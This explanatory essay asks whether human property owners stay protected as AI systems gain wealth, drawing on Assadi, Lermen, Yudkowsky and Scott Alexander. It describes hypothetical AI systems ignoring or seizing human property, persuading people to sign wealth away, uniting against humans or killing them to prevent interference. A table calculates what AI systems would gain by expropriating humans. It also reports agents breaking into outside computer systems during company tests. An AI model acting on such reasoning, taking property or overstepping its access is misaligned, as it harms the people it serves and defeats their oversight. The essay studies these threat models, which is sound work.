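The person would earn much less if machines were cheap to copy. If another machine cost $5 an hour to build and run, people would keep adding machines until an hour of machine time earned little more than $5. A machine that cleaned ten rooms an hour could then clean each one for about 50 cents, and a person who cleaned one room an hour could charge no more than that. People could still find work, as comparative advantage implies, but their wages might be too low to live on.

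Trade also protects workers better than it protects owners. White employers in South Africa wanted Black workers but still took their land, partly because people without land would work for less. AI systems that valued human labour might likewise be able to get it for less once people had no dividends to live on. Assadi's argument does not depend on human labour, so if its conditions held, passive owners would be better protected than they would be by trade.

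### What AI systems would want

Peasants wanted land to live on, and many had grievances against their landlords. AI systems inherit no such grievances. Landlords also could not choose what their tenants wanted, whereas companies on the owners' side decide how to train AI systems and so can try to shape what they want.

Training may therefore be the owners' greatest advantage, provided it works. On AXRP, Assadi says that Anthropic's model Claude already shows something like affection for people, though he and Filan agree that this reveals little about how other companies' models will turn out. AI systems could also seek property without having any grievance. Arbel and colleagues point out that almost any goal requires money, energy and computing power, and that an AI system cannot run without a computer.

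Denying AI systems any rights could give them something like a grievance. Assadi notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres, and thinks AI systems without rights would have a natural reason to unite against all humans. A company that took this risk would keep the profits but share the danger with everyone else. He compares this with Virginia after Nat Turner's 1831 slave rebellion, when someone in the legislature likened slaveholding to farming tigers, which may be profitable but endangers the neighbours.

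In *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen expects AI systems far more capable than people to ignore human claims whether or not they have a grievance. He describes property rights as entries in government databases. AI systems might well agree to respect each other's property, but humans would not be parties to that agreement, just as people do not recognise a dog's claim to a tree it has marked. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, comparing reliance on human law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

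Lermen adds that AI systems might not need to break the law, because they could talk people into signing their property away. Even a human financier got the future Duke of Leinster to give up his income in much this way. Lermen also doubts that a benevolent AI would protect today's owners. If it cared about humanity as a whole, it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

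He is surely right that a title is worth little without somebody to enforce it. But he mostly assumes an AI too powerful to need the existing system of property, while Assadi's argument is about the earlier period, when AI systems might still depend on it. Training does not yet make them reliably respect other people's property. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

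### Whether growth would make humans cheap to spare

AI systems with even a slight preference for leaving humans alone might do so if it cost them very little. Scott Alexander estimated that 1 per cent of all wealth could maintain today's living standards if the economy had grown a hundredfold. After thousandfold growth, 0.1 per cent would be enough, provided the things people need had not become more expensive.

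Land and energy are harder for AI systems to leave to humans while the economy is confined to Earth, because houses and farms occupy space that could be used for solar panels and data centres. If AI systems could build in space, they would give up very little by leaving Earth's land and energy to humans, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Lermen asks his readers to imagine being the AI and choosing between keeping the universe and giving it to the humans. The answer is easy if those are the only options, but the AI could also keep nearly everything and leave people enough to live on. Killing them would bring in few resources because, as Assadi observes, most of the matter humans control is not in their bodies. The things people have made weigh over a trillion tonnes, while people weigh less than half a billion tonnes.

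Respecting what humans own could be much more expensive for AI systems than keeping humans alive. If humans owned 30 per cent of all wealth, respecting their claims would cost AI systems that 30 per cent, however rich the economy became. The table shows what AI systems as a group would gain by taking all human property and dividing it among themselves in proportion to what each already had. If humans own a share *h* of all wealth, the gain is *h*/(1 − *h*) of the AI systems' existing wealth.

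| Human share of all wealth (%) | Gain to AI systems (% of what they already own) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 900 |

Suppose AI systems lost a fifth of what they already owned because a seizure made others trust them less. That loss would outweigh the gain only if humans held less than a sixth of all wealth. If humans held half, AI systems would expect a net gain unless they expected to lose everything they already owned.

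AI systems' fear of being expropriated next is therefore weakest at the beginning, when humans own nearly everything and AI systems have little to lose. This supports Assadi's case for letting AI systems acquire property early. He expects them to end up with most of the world's wealth anyway, because they will earn more than humans and invest it. As the human share shrank, AI systems would have less reason to take what was left.

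Growth would not remove every risk that sparing humans poses to AI systems. Filan says on AXRP that early AI systems would probably want to kill people mainly because people might stop them or build rival systems with different goals. To prevent that, AI systems could take the computers and chip factories and leave people their homes. Human owners would then lose the property that was supposed to support them and depend on whatever the AI systems chose to pay.
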